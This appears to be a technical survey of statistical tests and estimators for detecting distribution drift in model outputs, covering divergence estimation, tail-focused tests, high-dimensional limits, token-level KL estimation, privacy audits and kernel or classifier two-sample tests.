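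Tolerating harmless drift can also require many more samples. If the test must not flag drift that is small in KL divergence, the number of samples has to grow almost in proportion to r, as r/ln r. With a known reference, tolerating drift that is small in chi-square divergence requires no extra samples. As shown earlier, a small chi-square divergence limits the growth of very rare outputs much more strictly than a small KL divergence does.

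Their test for the Hellinger distance first checks rare outputs separately. It reports drift if outputs with a reference probability below 0.01ε²/r together make up at least 0.18ε² of the sample. With about 50,000 possible outputs and ε = 0.5, this group would include the one-in-a-billion output from the earlier example but not the one-in-a-million outputs. The threshold would be 4.5% of the sample, so an operator who wanted to detect a few occurrences would have to set it much lower.

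For the remaining outputs, the test adds up

((N − mq)² − N) / (mq)

where N is the number of times an output appears, q is its reference probability and m is the average sample size (the test draws the exact size at random). Subtracting N makes the sum average zero without drift, which removes the kind of inflation that raised the order-2 sum from 1 to 51. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million output that appears once contributes about −2, and one that appears twice contributes about 1,996. The test thus treats repeated sightings of the same rare output as evidence and single sightings as normal.

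### Tests for extreme scores

Sometimes the operator can score outputs, for example by toxicity, and wants to know whether extreme scores have become more common. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Phi-Divergences* (Jager and Wellner, 2007) studies a family of tests for this situation, assuming that the score is continuous and its reference distribution is known.

The test converts each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high under the reference distribution. Without drift, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest scores have p-values close to 0. For every cut-off x, the test compares the share of p-values below x with the expected share, x. It treats each share as a distribution with two outcomes, below x or not, calculates the divergence between the two distributions, and uses the largest divergence over all cut-offs.

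Each cut-off creates only two kinds of output, so every order ranks surpluses at the same cut-off in the same way. The order can change the ranking only between surpluses at different cut-offs. Order 2 gives the higher criticism test, and order 1 gives the Berk–Jones test.

Jager and Wellner apply these tests to a large set of measurements with a standard normal reference, in which a small share of the measurements has shifted upwards. A detection boundary gives the smallest shift that any test can find reliably. If there are m measurements, a share m^(−β) of them has shifted, and the shift is √(2c ln m) standard deviations, the boundary is

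c = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾

c = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1

With a million measurements, the formula gives a boundary of about 1.7 standard deviations if 251 have shifted, 2.6 if 32 have shifted and 3.6 if 4 have shifted. Above the boundary, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both approach zero as the number of measurements grows. Below it, even a test designed for that exact share and shift fails. Jager and Wellner prove that every order from −1 to 2 has this boundary, so changing the order within that range doesn't make smaller shifts detectable in very large samples.

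In smaller samples, the order affects how a test distributes its permitted false alarms. Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, rank the measurements by size and calculate each one's chance of causing a false alarm on its own. For 1,000 measurements and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, an even distribution would give each rank a chance of 0.1075%. At every order they examine, from −1 to 2, the most extreme measurements have a higher chance than those in the middle. The difference is greatest at order 2 and smallest at order 1. Order 2 therefore reacts more readily to a few extreme measurements, but leaves less of the permitted false-alarm rate for detecting other changes.

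The whole family's focus on extremes is also a weakness. Jager and Wellner warn that these tests may have almost no power against some small changes in the middle of the distribution.

A high-order test can detect drift reliably and still give a useless estimate of the drift's size. If every group of extreme scores with reference probability x now has probability √x, a group that used to make up one reply in a million now makes up one in a thousand. The true value of the order-2 statistic is then 0.5, but Jager and Wellner show that the estimate doesn't converge to this value as the sample grows. In the large-sample limit, half of all estimates are above 2, and one in 20 is above 200.

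The alarm still works, because without drift the statistic shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But an operator who read a value of 200 as unusually serious drift would be misled by one or a few extreme scores. At orders between 0 and 1, the estimate always approaches the true value. Jager and Wellner suggest order 1/2 as a compromise, because it has this property and the same detection boundary as order 2.

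*Signal detection via Phi-divergences for general mixtures* (Ditzhaus, 2018) extends the result about the detection boundary to every order and to a range of non-normal distributions. In the models studied, these tests have no power exactly on the boundary at any order, while a likelihood-ratio test still has some. The likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the data with and without a specific drift, so the operator has to know what share of the outputs has changed and how.

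Ditzhaus also warns that the usual formula for the alarm threshold is accurate only for enormous samples. If the reference is known, the operator can avoid this problem by simulating the threshold, as described earlier.

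## Why are divergences hard to estimate in high dimensions?

The estimates so far have used a few categories or a single score for each output. But an image has thousands of pixels, an embedding (a list of numbers a model uses to represent a text or image) often has about a thousand entries, and a reply can have hundreds of tokens. With such data, a sample large enough to detect drift easily may be far too small to estimate the divergence.

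### A thousand small shifts

Suppose each output has 1,000 independent features, and each feature has a standard normal distribution under the reference. In the deployed distribution, the mean of every feature is 0.1 standard deviations higher. Shifting one feature by s standard deviations gives a Rényi divergence of order α equal to αs²/2 nats. Divergences add across independent features, so the total is 5α nats. The KL divergence (α = 1) is 5 nats, and the order-2 divergence is 10 nats.

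A simple test detects this drift. The operator collects 100 outputs from each side, computes the difference in means for each of the 1,000 features, and sums the squared differences. Without drift, the sum averages 20, with a standard deviation of 0.89. The drift adds 10 to the average, which is about 11 standard deviations. With only 20 outputs from each side, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still detects the drift about 70% of the time.

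The order-2 divergence is much harder to estimate. A value of 10 nats means the probability ratio averages e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over the deployed outputs. Half of that average comes from about one output in 1,300, and a sample of 100 has only a 7.5% chance of containing such an output. Averaging the squared ratio over the reference outputs gives the same value, but half of that average comes from about one output in 8 billion.

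In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratios as well as the KL divergence. If the ratios were known, the average log ratio over 100 outputs would typically be within about 0.3 nats of the true divergence, because the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.2 under the deployed distribution.

In the table, the number of features changes, but each feature still shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. The last column gives the effect of the drift on the test with 100 outputs on each side.

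| Features | KL divergence (nats) | Average squared ratio under Q | Effect on the test (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 35 |

More features make the drift easier to detect and the order-2 divergence harder to estimate, because shifts too small to notice individually can add up to a large divergence. A single feature shifted by 3.16 standard deviations would produce exactly the same large ratios, so the number of features isn't their direct cause.

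The test works so well because the drift affects the means. It would miss a change only in the correlations between features. Detecting that kind of change calls for a more general method, such as a kernel or classifier test.

### How many samples an average of ratios needs

Importance sampling also uses averages of probability ratios. It estimates averages under one distribution using samples from another, weighting each sample by its probability ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate takes about e^KL samples, provided that the log ratio stays fairly close to its average. The estimate is accurate with far more samples than this, but can be badly wrong with far fewer.

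In the Gaussian example, e^KL is 148, but 148 samples may be far too few. The required number also depends on the spread of the log ratio, and adding one standard deviation to the exponent multiplies that number by 24.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) bases the sample size on the chi-square divergence instead, which would suggest more than 22,000 samples here. The two sample sizes differ because the chi-square approach controls the mean squared error, which gives great weight to very rare, very large errors. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this often requires more samples than are needed for good performance. The mean squared error can be infinite when the KL divergence is finite, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out.

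An operator can't safely judge an estimate's accuracy from the variation within the sample. If the sample contains none of the very large ratios, its ratios vary much less than those in the full distribution, so the estimate looks more precise than it is.

### Bins, neighbours and classifiers

Binning turns features into categories, but the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features. Splitting each of 1,000 features into just two bins creates about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Every output in a realistic sample then has its own combination, so the two samples being compared share none and the plug-in KL estimate is infinite.

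The operator could instead bin each feature separately and add up the 1,000 divergences. This ignores dependence between features, and it performs badly even in the Gaussian example, where the features are independent. With one bin above the reference mean and one below it, the true total falls from 5 nats to 3.2 because the bins discard information. With 100 deployed outputs and known reference probabilities, chance adds about 0.005 nats per feature, or 5 nats in total. The estimate for an unchanged model would therefore be about 5 nats, which is larger than the true binned divergence of 3.2 nats for the drifted model.

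Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins. For each deployed output, they measure the distance to the nearest other deployed output and to the nearest reference output. If the reference neighbour is much farther away, the reference distribution is probably sparse there and the probability ratio is high. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius, so the estimated log ratio is

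d × ln(distance to reference neighbour / distance to deployed neighbour)

plus a small correction if the samples differ in size. Averaging over the deployed outputs gives an estimate of KL divergence.

The nearest-neighbour estimate works well with a few dimensions and plenty of data. In the Gaussian example with 100 outputs from each distribution, the nearest deployed output is typically about 42.5 units away, hardly closer than the average of about 44.7. The probabilities change greatly over such a distance, so the estimate averages only about 2.6 nats instead of 5. The estimate is also noisy, because a 1% change in one distance changes that output's log ratio by 10 nats.

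Density-ratio estimators learn the ratio directly, often with a classifier trained to distinguish deployed outputs from reference outputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an output a probability c of being deployed, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c).

A classifier can sort outputs well and still estimate the ratios poorly. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 lead to the same decision, but the ratios are 99 and 9,999, which is a large difference at order 2. When there are more features than outputs, even a linear classifier can normally separate the two training samples perfectly, whether or not there is any drift. The estimated ratios for those samples can then grow without limit, so the operator needs to evaluate the ratios on separate data.

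### Training a network to bound the divergence

Variational estimators use a formula that turns a divergence into a maximisation problem. For KL divergence, this is the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

KL(P‖Q) = maximum over f of [average of f under P − ln(average of e^f under Q)]

For any function f, the value is at most the KL divergence, and it equals the KL divergence when f is the log ratio. The operator trains a neural network as f to make the value as high as possible, using only samples from P and Q.

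When sample averages replace the true averages, however, the estimate may exceed the KL divergence. Suppose the two distributions are identical, but the network memorises the samples and returns 50 for every deployed output and 0 for every reference output. The estimate is then 50 nats, although the true divergence is 0. Evaluating the network on new samples reveals this mistake, but the estimate still misses rare outputs that are absent from the new samples too.

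*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the problem remains even if the network finds the exact log ratio. In that case e^f is the ratio itself, and its true average under Q is 1. An estimate of this average from n reference samples has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. In the Gaussian example with 100 samples, this lower limit is about 1.5, and the actual variance is about 220. If the estimated average were 0.3 instead of 1, the KL estimate would be 1.2 nats too high.

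Song and Ermon reduce the variance by limiting how large or small each ratio in this average can be. In the Gaussian example, keeping ratios between e⁻⁵ and e⁵ cuts the variance of a single ratio from about 22,000 to 34, but makes the KL estimate about 0.5 nats too high. The lower variance may be worth this bias for KL divergence, but limiting the ratios makes less sense at high orders, which are used to give weight to the largest ones.

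Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. An estimate of it should be zero for independent quantities, should not rise with further processing of the data, and should double for two independent copies of the data. No estimator tested on images met all three requirements.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) argues that some distributions cause high variance in a wide range of estimators, so a better estimator may not help. Published tests may also understate the difficulty. Most used synthetic data with only about 10 dimensions per variable, according to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025).

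### A limit of ln N

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on any method, with or without neural networks, that uses N reference samples to compute a lower bound on KL(P‖Q). If the bound is correct with high probability whatever the distributions are, it will almost never exceed ln N, even if the method knows P exactly.

The proof compares Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every output at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the ratio of P to the mixture never exceeds N, and the KL divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a 25% chance that N samples from the mixture all come from Q. A method that often reported a lower bound above ln N for samples from Q would therefore also do so too often for the mixture, where that bound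 is false.

With 100 reference samples, the limit is 4.6 nats, so no such method can reliably show that the Gaussian example has a KL divergence of 5 nats. A million samples raise the limit only to 13.8 nats. With 10,000 features, the KL divergence is 50 nats, and a lower bound that high would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for two distributions known only from samples.

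The limit concerns the size of the divergence, so it doesn't prevent the test on means from detecting the drift. It also doesn't apply if the operator can compute the reference probabilities. For any probability distribution M, the average of ln(M(x)/Q(x)) over deployed outputs is at most KL(P‖Q). The operator could estimate this lower bound by fitting M to some of the deployed outputs and computing the average on others, without estimating an average under Q.

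### Rényi divergence in privacy audits

Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, extend the Donsker–Varadhan formula to other orders. With the usual scaling, it becomes

D_α(P‖Q) = maximum over f of [α/(α − 1) · ln(average of e^((α−1)f) under P) − ln(average of e^(αf) under Q)]

The best f is again the log ratio. At order 2, the formula then uses the average ratio under P and the average squared ratio under Q, which are both e¹⁰ in the Gaussian example. The logarithm of the average under Q is therefore 10, but an estimate from 100 reference samples will usually be below 4.

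One experiment by Birrell and colleagues used outputs with 5,000 features, all computed from only four random numbers. The neural estimator came close to the true divergence at low orders such as 0.2 and 0.3, but failed to converge at order 0.9 and for KL divergence. They describe orders above 1 as even harder to estimate.

Privacy auditors often need to estimate Rényi divergences of large order. Rényi differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence between the distributions of results with and without one person's data. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) notes that this limit closely matches the original, strict definition of differential privacy only when the order is large.

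In *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) use the extended formula to audit image classifiers. They repeatedly train a classifier with and without one extra image, then record its loss (a measure of prediction error) on that image. A small network estimates the Rényi divergence from 500 losses with the extra image and 500 without. They use only orders up to 2 because earlier experiments had shown large errors at higher orders.

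The table compares their order-2 estimates with the most that the privacy guarantee allows. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Guaranteed maximum (nats) | Estimate for MNIST | Estimate for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

The estimates are close to the maximum at first, then level off. The last row is for two normal distributions 3.16 standard deviations apart, which have the same divergences as the example with 1,000 features. These data have only one dimension, so the low estimates can't be due to the number of features.

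An estimate below the maximum isn't necessarily wrong, since the loss on one image may reveal less than the guarantee allows. But an older auditing method, which relies on a Gaussian model of privacy, gave 5.3 and 6.6 nats for the last row. At order 1.25, where the maximum for the same noise level is 6.25 nats, the new estimates were 3.9 and 4.6 nats, higher than the older method's.

The estimator can also give values that are too high. When Kim and colleagues changed one training setting for CIFAR-10, the average estimate was 7.0 nats, although the true value was guaranteed to be at most 4 nats.

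Their theory helps explain why divergences of large order α are hard to estimate. If the network's output can lie anywhere between −M and M, their bound on the estimation error contains a factor of about e^(2αM). For M = 5, this factor is about 500 million at order 2 and about 10⁴³ at order 10. The bound covers only the error from sampling. Even without that error, the best value the network can represent may be below the true divergence.

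Kim and colleagues point out that samples can show that a Rényi divergence is large, but can't show that it is small without further assumptions, because an output missing from the samples might have an enormous ratio between its probabilities under the two distributions. Similarly, in the earlier results, no fixed sample size could guarantee finding some kinds of drift. An audit can therefore reveal that a privacy guarantee is broken, but can't confirm from samples alone that it holds.

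### Formulas with less variance

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2022), in *Function-space regularized Rényi divergences*, derive another formula for the same divergences. It uses a function g that is always negative:

D_α(P‖Q) = maximum over g of [α · (average of g under Q) + α/(α − 1) · ln(average of |g|^((α−1)/α) under P)] + ln α + 1

The average under Q is no longer inside a logarithm. For the best g, the term with this average should equal −1. If the sample lacks the rare outputs that matter most, the term lies between −1 and 0, so its error is at most 1 nat. In the Donsker–Varadhan version, missing the same outputs can cause an error of many nats.

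In a comparison on normal distributions with 1,000 features, the new formula had much lower variance and error than the old one at high orders or when the distributions were far apart. The old formula worked well only when the order and the shift were both modest. The results were similar with a single feature. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) uses the new formula to estimate privacy loss for a method whose outputs are easy to sample but whose probabilities are too hard to compute.

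One can also limit how quickly g can vary between similar outputs, which keeps the result finite even when the deployed model produces something the reference never does. However, the result can be much smaller than the Rényi divergence, so a low value no longer bounds how likely a rare output has become.

The limited version can still be useful for detection. Birrell and colleagues tested it on bone marrow cells, with 16 protein measurements per cell, by mixing a few cells from leukaemia patients into samples from healthy people. They measured the fraction of comparisons in which a mixed sample scored higher than a purely healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With 100,000 cells, 0.5% of them from patients, this fraction was 0.70 at order 2, 0.49 at order 10 and 1.00 at order infinity. With 20,000 cells, it was only 0.79 at order infinity. Order infinity did best overall, but raising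 the order doesn't steadily improve detection, since order 10 did worse than order 2.

### Sequences of tokens

For language models, the main high-dimensional data are sequences of tokens. Small changes at each token can add up to a large divergence between whole replies. If the KL divergence is 0.05 nats per token, the KL divergence over 200-token replies is 10 nats. If the change is also similar after every prefix (the text so far) and all the token ratios are close to 1, the order-2 divergence is about 20 nats, and the average ratio over deployed replies is about 500 million.

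KL divergence has a property that makes it much easier to estimate. The log ratio of a reply is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so

KL(P‖Q) = sum over positions of the average KL divergence between the two next-token distributions

Each average is over prefixes that the deployed model writes. Once a reply has ended, later positions add nothing.

Divergences of finite order other than 1 don't split up this way. They depend on powers of the ratio, and a reply's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a large ratio early in the reply multiplies everything that follows. Suppose both models begin 1% of replies with the word "Override" and behave identically after any other first word. After "Override", the deployed model always continues with one particular token, which the reference model produces only 1% of the time.

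The next-token divergence after "Override" is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at every order. Averaging over first words gives 0.046 nats, which is the correct KL divergence for the whole sequence. The order-2 divergence is

ln(0.99 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.69 nats

or 15 times the average. At order 1/2, the divergence is only 0.018 nats. An operator who averages the Rényi divergences of individual tokens is therefore not measuring the Rényi divergence of whole replies. Adding up the largest divergence possible at each position gives a valid upper limit, but here that limit is 4.6 nats.

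The standard KL estimate, the average log ratio over sampled replies, is correct on average but varies a lot and can even be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) still sample replies, but at each position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up the results over the reply. This requires every next-token probability from both models, but no extra model runs.

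Rao–Blackwellization replaces the log ratio of the token the model sampled with the average log ratio over all the tokens it could have sampled. This never increases the variance, and the estimate can't be negative.

Amini and colleagues tested the new method on a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews and a copy they had fine-tuned to write positive ones. The KL divergence between the two models was 6.76 nats. With 512 prompts and one reply per prompt, the new method reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. The standard method would need about twice as many replies to be as precise.

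Another popular estimator, which adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each reply's log ratio, did much worse. The added term prevents negative estimates and should not change the average. In the experiment, this estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The deployed model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the reference, which made Q(x)/P(x) very large. In the Gaussian example, adding the same term would raise the variance for a single output from 10 to about 22,000.

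Amini and colleagues' method can also count some outputs that never appear in the sample. If a dangerous token could follow a common prefix, its probability enters the calculation even if the model didn't choose it. But if the token follows only a rare prefix, the sample must include that prefix for the method to count the token. In the "Override" example, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of not containing the word, in which case the estimated KL divergence is exactly zero.

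## Which shift tests work on images, embeddings and other high-dimensional data?

An operator doesn't need to estimate a divergence to test whether a batch of images or embeddings has changed. The test only needs a statistic that tends to be larger under drift and a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Many statistics qualify, but they respond to different kinds of change.

### Testing each feature separately

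The simplest approach compares one feature at a time. For each feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off where the two samples differ most in the share of values below it. A standard formula turns this difference into a p-value, and the Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of features tested.

Tests that compare one feature at a time miss changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match in the reference distribution but always differ in the deployed one. Each feature still equals 1 half the time, so no test on a single feature can detect the shift, even though the two distributions have no outputs in common.

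*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., 2026) simulated five families of data streams in which the relation between the inputs and a label changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. Most tests on single input features detected nothing in four families, and their detections in the fifth were due to an error in the data generator. Tests that examined the inputs and label together, including the kernel tests described below, detected the change in all five.

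### One changed feature among a thousand

A global test combines all features into one number, such as the sum of squared differences in means from the previous section. It can detect many small shifts that add up, but it dilutes a change in a single feature.

Suppose only one feature shifts, by 1 standard deviation, in the previous section's example of 1,000 independent standard normal features and 100 outputs from each side. The shift adds 1 to the sum, which is about 1.1 times the sum's standard deviation without drift. In a test on the shifted feature alone, the difference in means has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the same shift is about 7 standard deviations. The global test is weaker because the other 999 features add noise without any information about the drift.

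The table shows what happens as the number of unchanged features grows, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Features | Effect on the global test (standard deviations) | Power of the global test | Power of separate tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 10% | 99.4% |

Separate tests do worse when the drift is spread out. If all 1,000 features shift by 0.032 standard deviations, the total squared shift is the same as before and the global test's power stays at 30%. The power of the separate tests falls to about 7%, barely above their false-alarm rate.

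### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a global measure that can also detect changes other than shifts in the mean. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2γ²))

which equals 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two outputs can be and still count as similar. The squared MMD is

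MMD²(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same, because outputs are then as similar across the samples as within them. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, notes that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

The threshold usually comes from a permutation test, which calculates the similarity of every pair once, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "deployed". This is slow for large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. One remedy is to compare only some of the pairs and calculate the threshold from a formula. On CIFAR-10 photographs, *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) found that such a test was about 1,000 times faster than one with 1,000 shuffles,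 with no evident loss of power.

Another remedy, random Fourier features, evaluates a few hundred randomly chosen cosine functions on each output. The squared distance between the two samples' average values approximates MMD², and computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size.

### Kernel tests lose power in high dimensions

Ramdas, Jakkam Reddi and colleagues (2015) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the power of kernel tests can fall sharply in high dimensions. Some researchers had believed that these tests work well there because the error in an MMD estimate doesn't grow with the number of features.

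In earlier simulations, the drift often grew with the number of features, which hid the loss of power. If every feature shifts by 1 standard deviation, each new feature adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. Ramdas and colleagues proposed keeping the KL divergence constant for a fair comparison, for example by shifting only one feature however many there are. When they did this, power fell as the number of features grew, at every bandwidth they tried.

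For standard normal features, they derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ ‖difference in means‖² / (γ² (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

where d is the number of features. When one feature shifts by 1 standard deviation and the bandwidth is √d, MMD² falls from about 0.033 with 10 features to 0.00037 with 1,000. The chance variation in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the drift becomes harder to distinguish from noise. At this bandwidth, MMD² is nearly proportional to the squared difference in means, and the dilution is about the same as in the table above.

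A poor bandwidth can make MMD² much smaller. With γ = 1 and 1,000 features, MMD² is about 10⁻²³⁹, because even two outputs from the same distribution are so far apart that their kernel similarity is almost zero. The usual median heuristic sets γ to the median distance between outputs in the pooled sample. It gave the highest power in the Gaussian experiment, but larger bandwidths worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

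More data can make up for extra features. In *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2015) studied how well a faster version of MMD detects shifts in the mean when the signal-to-noise ratio is constant. They proved that its power approaches 1 if the number of samples grows faster than the number of features. For the sum of squared differences, the number of samples only has to grow with the square root of the number of features.

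### Learning the kernel from data

The operator can train a neural network to provide the kernel instead of fixing it in advance. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes the usual method, which trains the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation. This roughly maximises the test's power. The operator then fixes the kernel and runs a permutation test on held-out data, since the network may have learned chance differences in the training data.

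Splitting the data leaves fewer outputs for the test. It can also make monitoring require a lot of computation, because the operator has to train a new kernel for every batch. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) avoided learned kernels for this reason. Other methods combine several standard kernels, so the operator doesn't have to pick one bandwidth.

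The result of a kernel-based test can depend heavily on the kernel's width. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) applied such a test to learned embeddings of 8,500 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1, a test set assembled later and meant to follow the same distribution. The difference was 2.2 standard deviations with the narrowest kernel and more than 10 with the wider ones.

### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

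A classifier can find differences without a kernel. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes training one to tell reference outputs from deployed ones, then measuring its accuracy on held-out outputs. If there is no drift and the held-out set has equal numbers from each side, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the binomial distribution gives the threshold for flagging drift. With 200 held-out outputs, the classifier would get 113 or more right by chance about 4% of the time.

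The accuracy is related to total variation. The best possible classifier assigns each output to the distribution that gives it the higher probability. With equal numbers from each side, its accuracy is

½ (1 + TV(P, Q))

For any classifier, 2 × accuracy − 1 is at most the total variation, apart from sampling error in the measured accuracy. This value is a good estimate of the total variation only if the classifier is close to the best possible one. The support assistant's total variation is 0.10, so a classifier's accuracy can be at most 55%.

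With many features and little data, a trained classifier may be far less accurate than the best possible one. For example, when one of 1,000 features shifts by 1 standard deviation, the total variation is 0.38 and the best possible accuracy is 69%. A simple classifier that averages 50 outputs from each distribution and assigns new outputs to the nearer average is only about 53% accurate, because of noise in the other 999 features. Estimating the total variation from that accuracy gives only 0.06.

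The classifier's probabilities hold more information than its yes-or-no answers. Its log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct side. When each side supplies the same number of examples, ln 2 minus the true log loss is at most the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the best possible classifier makes the two equal.

Nearest neighbours can replace a trained classifier. In large samples of equal size, an output's nearest neighbour comes from the same side with probability ½ (1 + HP), where HP is the Henze–Penrose divergence:

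HP(P, Q) = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

For the support assistant, HP is 0.024. *Divergence*, in the documentation for the DataEval software library, recommends HP for tracking the size of drift on a scale from 0 to 1. It warns that estimates can be too high when the sample is small for the number of dimensions.

### Rabanser and colleagues' comparison

Compressing the data before testing reduces the number of features that add noise. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several compression methods on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixel values per image, and on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072.

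The simulated shifts added noise to images, rotated, moved or enlarged them, removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Some shifts combined these changes. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 images from the changed data, except for the MMD tests, which used at most 1,000 because they require more computation.

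Some methods reduced each image to 32 numbers using principal components, random projections or autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it). Another method ran the images through a classifier trained to recognise digits or objects, and tested the probabilities it gave to the ten classes. The table shows the average share of shifts that some of the methods detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

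| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, separate tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing each class probability separately worked best overall. Theory supports this method when only the proportions of the classes change, but the method also worked for many other shifts. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

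The best method still missed many changes, detecting the weakest noise in only 10% of cases even with 10,000 images. Each setting had just five random splits of the data, so small differences between methods mean little.

The tests also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

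### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this comparison in 2026. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points for separate tests on raw pixels, separate tests on random projections, and MMD. They didn't repeat the test on class probabilities, which was the best method in the 2019 comparison, so their results don't show whether it still performs best.

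Results for the three methods vary widely between datasets. With 1,000 images, all three detected every combined change to the images and classes on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Of the changes designed to fool a classifier, MMD detected 7% on CIFAR-10 and the separate tests detected none.

Other recent comparisons favour kernels that adapt to the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compared adaptive kernel tests with classifier tests on Blob, a synthetic dataset, and on MNIST. All tests had false-alarm rates near or below 5%. The classifier tests, which used half the data for training, had less power than the adaptive kernel tests on Blob. With 90 samples per side, however, every test had less than 21% power.

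*DUAL* (2025) learns several different kernels and combines them. It had the highest power on Blob, on real versus computer-generated MNIST digits, and on ImageNet versus ImageNetV2, two large sets of photographs. The other methods tested included a single learned kernel, two methods that combine standard kernels, and a classifier test.

*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) borrows a training method from image generators and reports particularly good results on images from different sources. All three papers compare their own new tests with older ones, so they are better evidence that adapting to the data helps than that any one of the new tests is best.

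For text, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared embeddings of human-written abstracts with those of GPT-4 abstracts. Most of the tests distinguished them reliably with moderate sample sizes. The paper's own test counts how often a reference output's nearest neighbour is another reference output. The formula for its threshold didn't control false alarms properly on these embeddings, but setting the threshold by shuffling the labels did.

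In simulations with 250 samples per side and up to 2,500 features, MMD and a classical test of means were best at detecting a shift in the mean. The new test was best at detecting a change in spread, while an older version that adds up the matches from both sides lost almost all its power. In high dimensions, outputs from a wider distribution lie so far apart that their nearest neighbours usually come from the narrower one. The wider distribution then has too few matches and the narrower one too many, so the two effects cancel in the total.

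Pullu and colleagues tested for shift in 137.5 million rows from the production recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. They gave each row an artificial label, changed the labelling rule partway through, and compared 50 successive batches with a fixed reference, using 11 columns of data.

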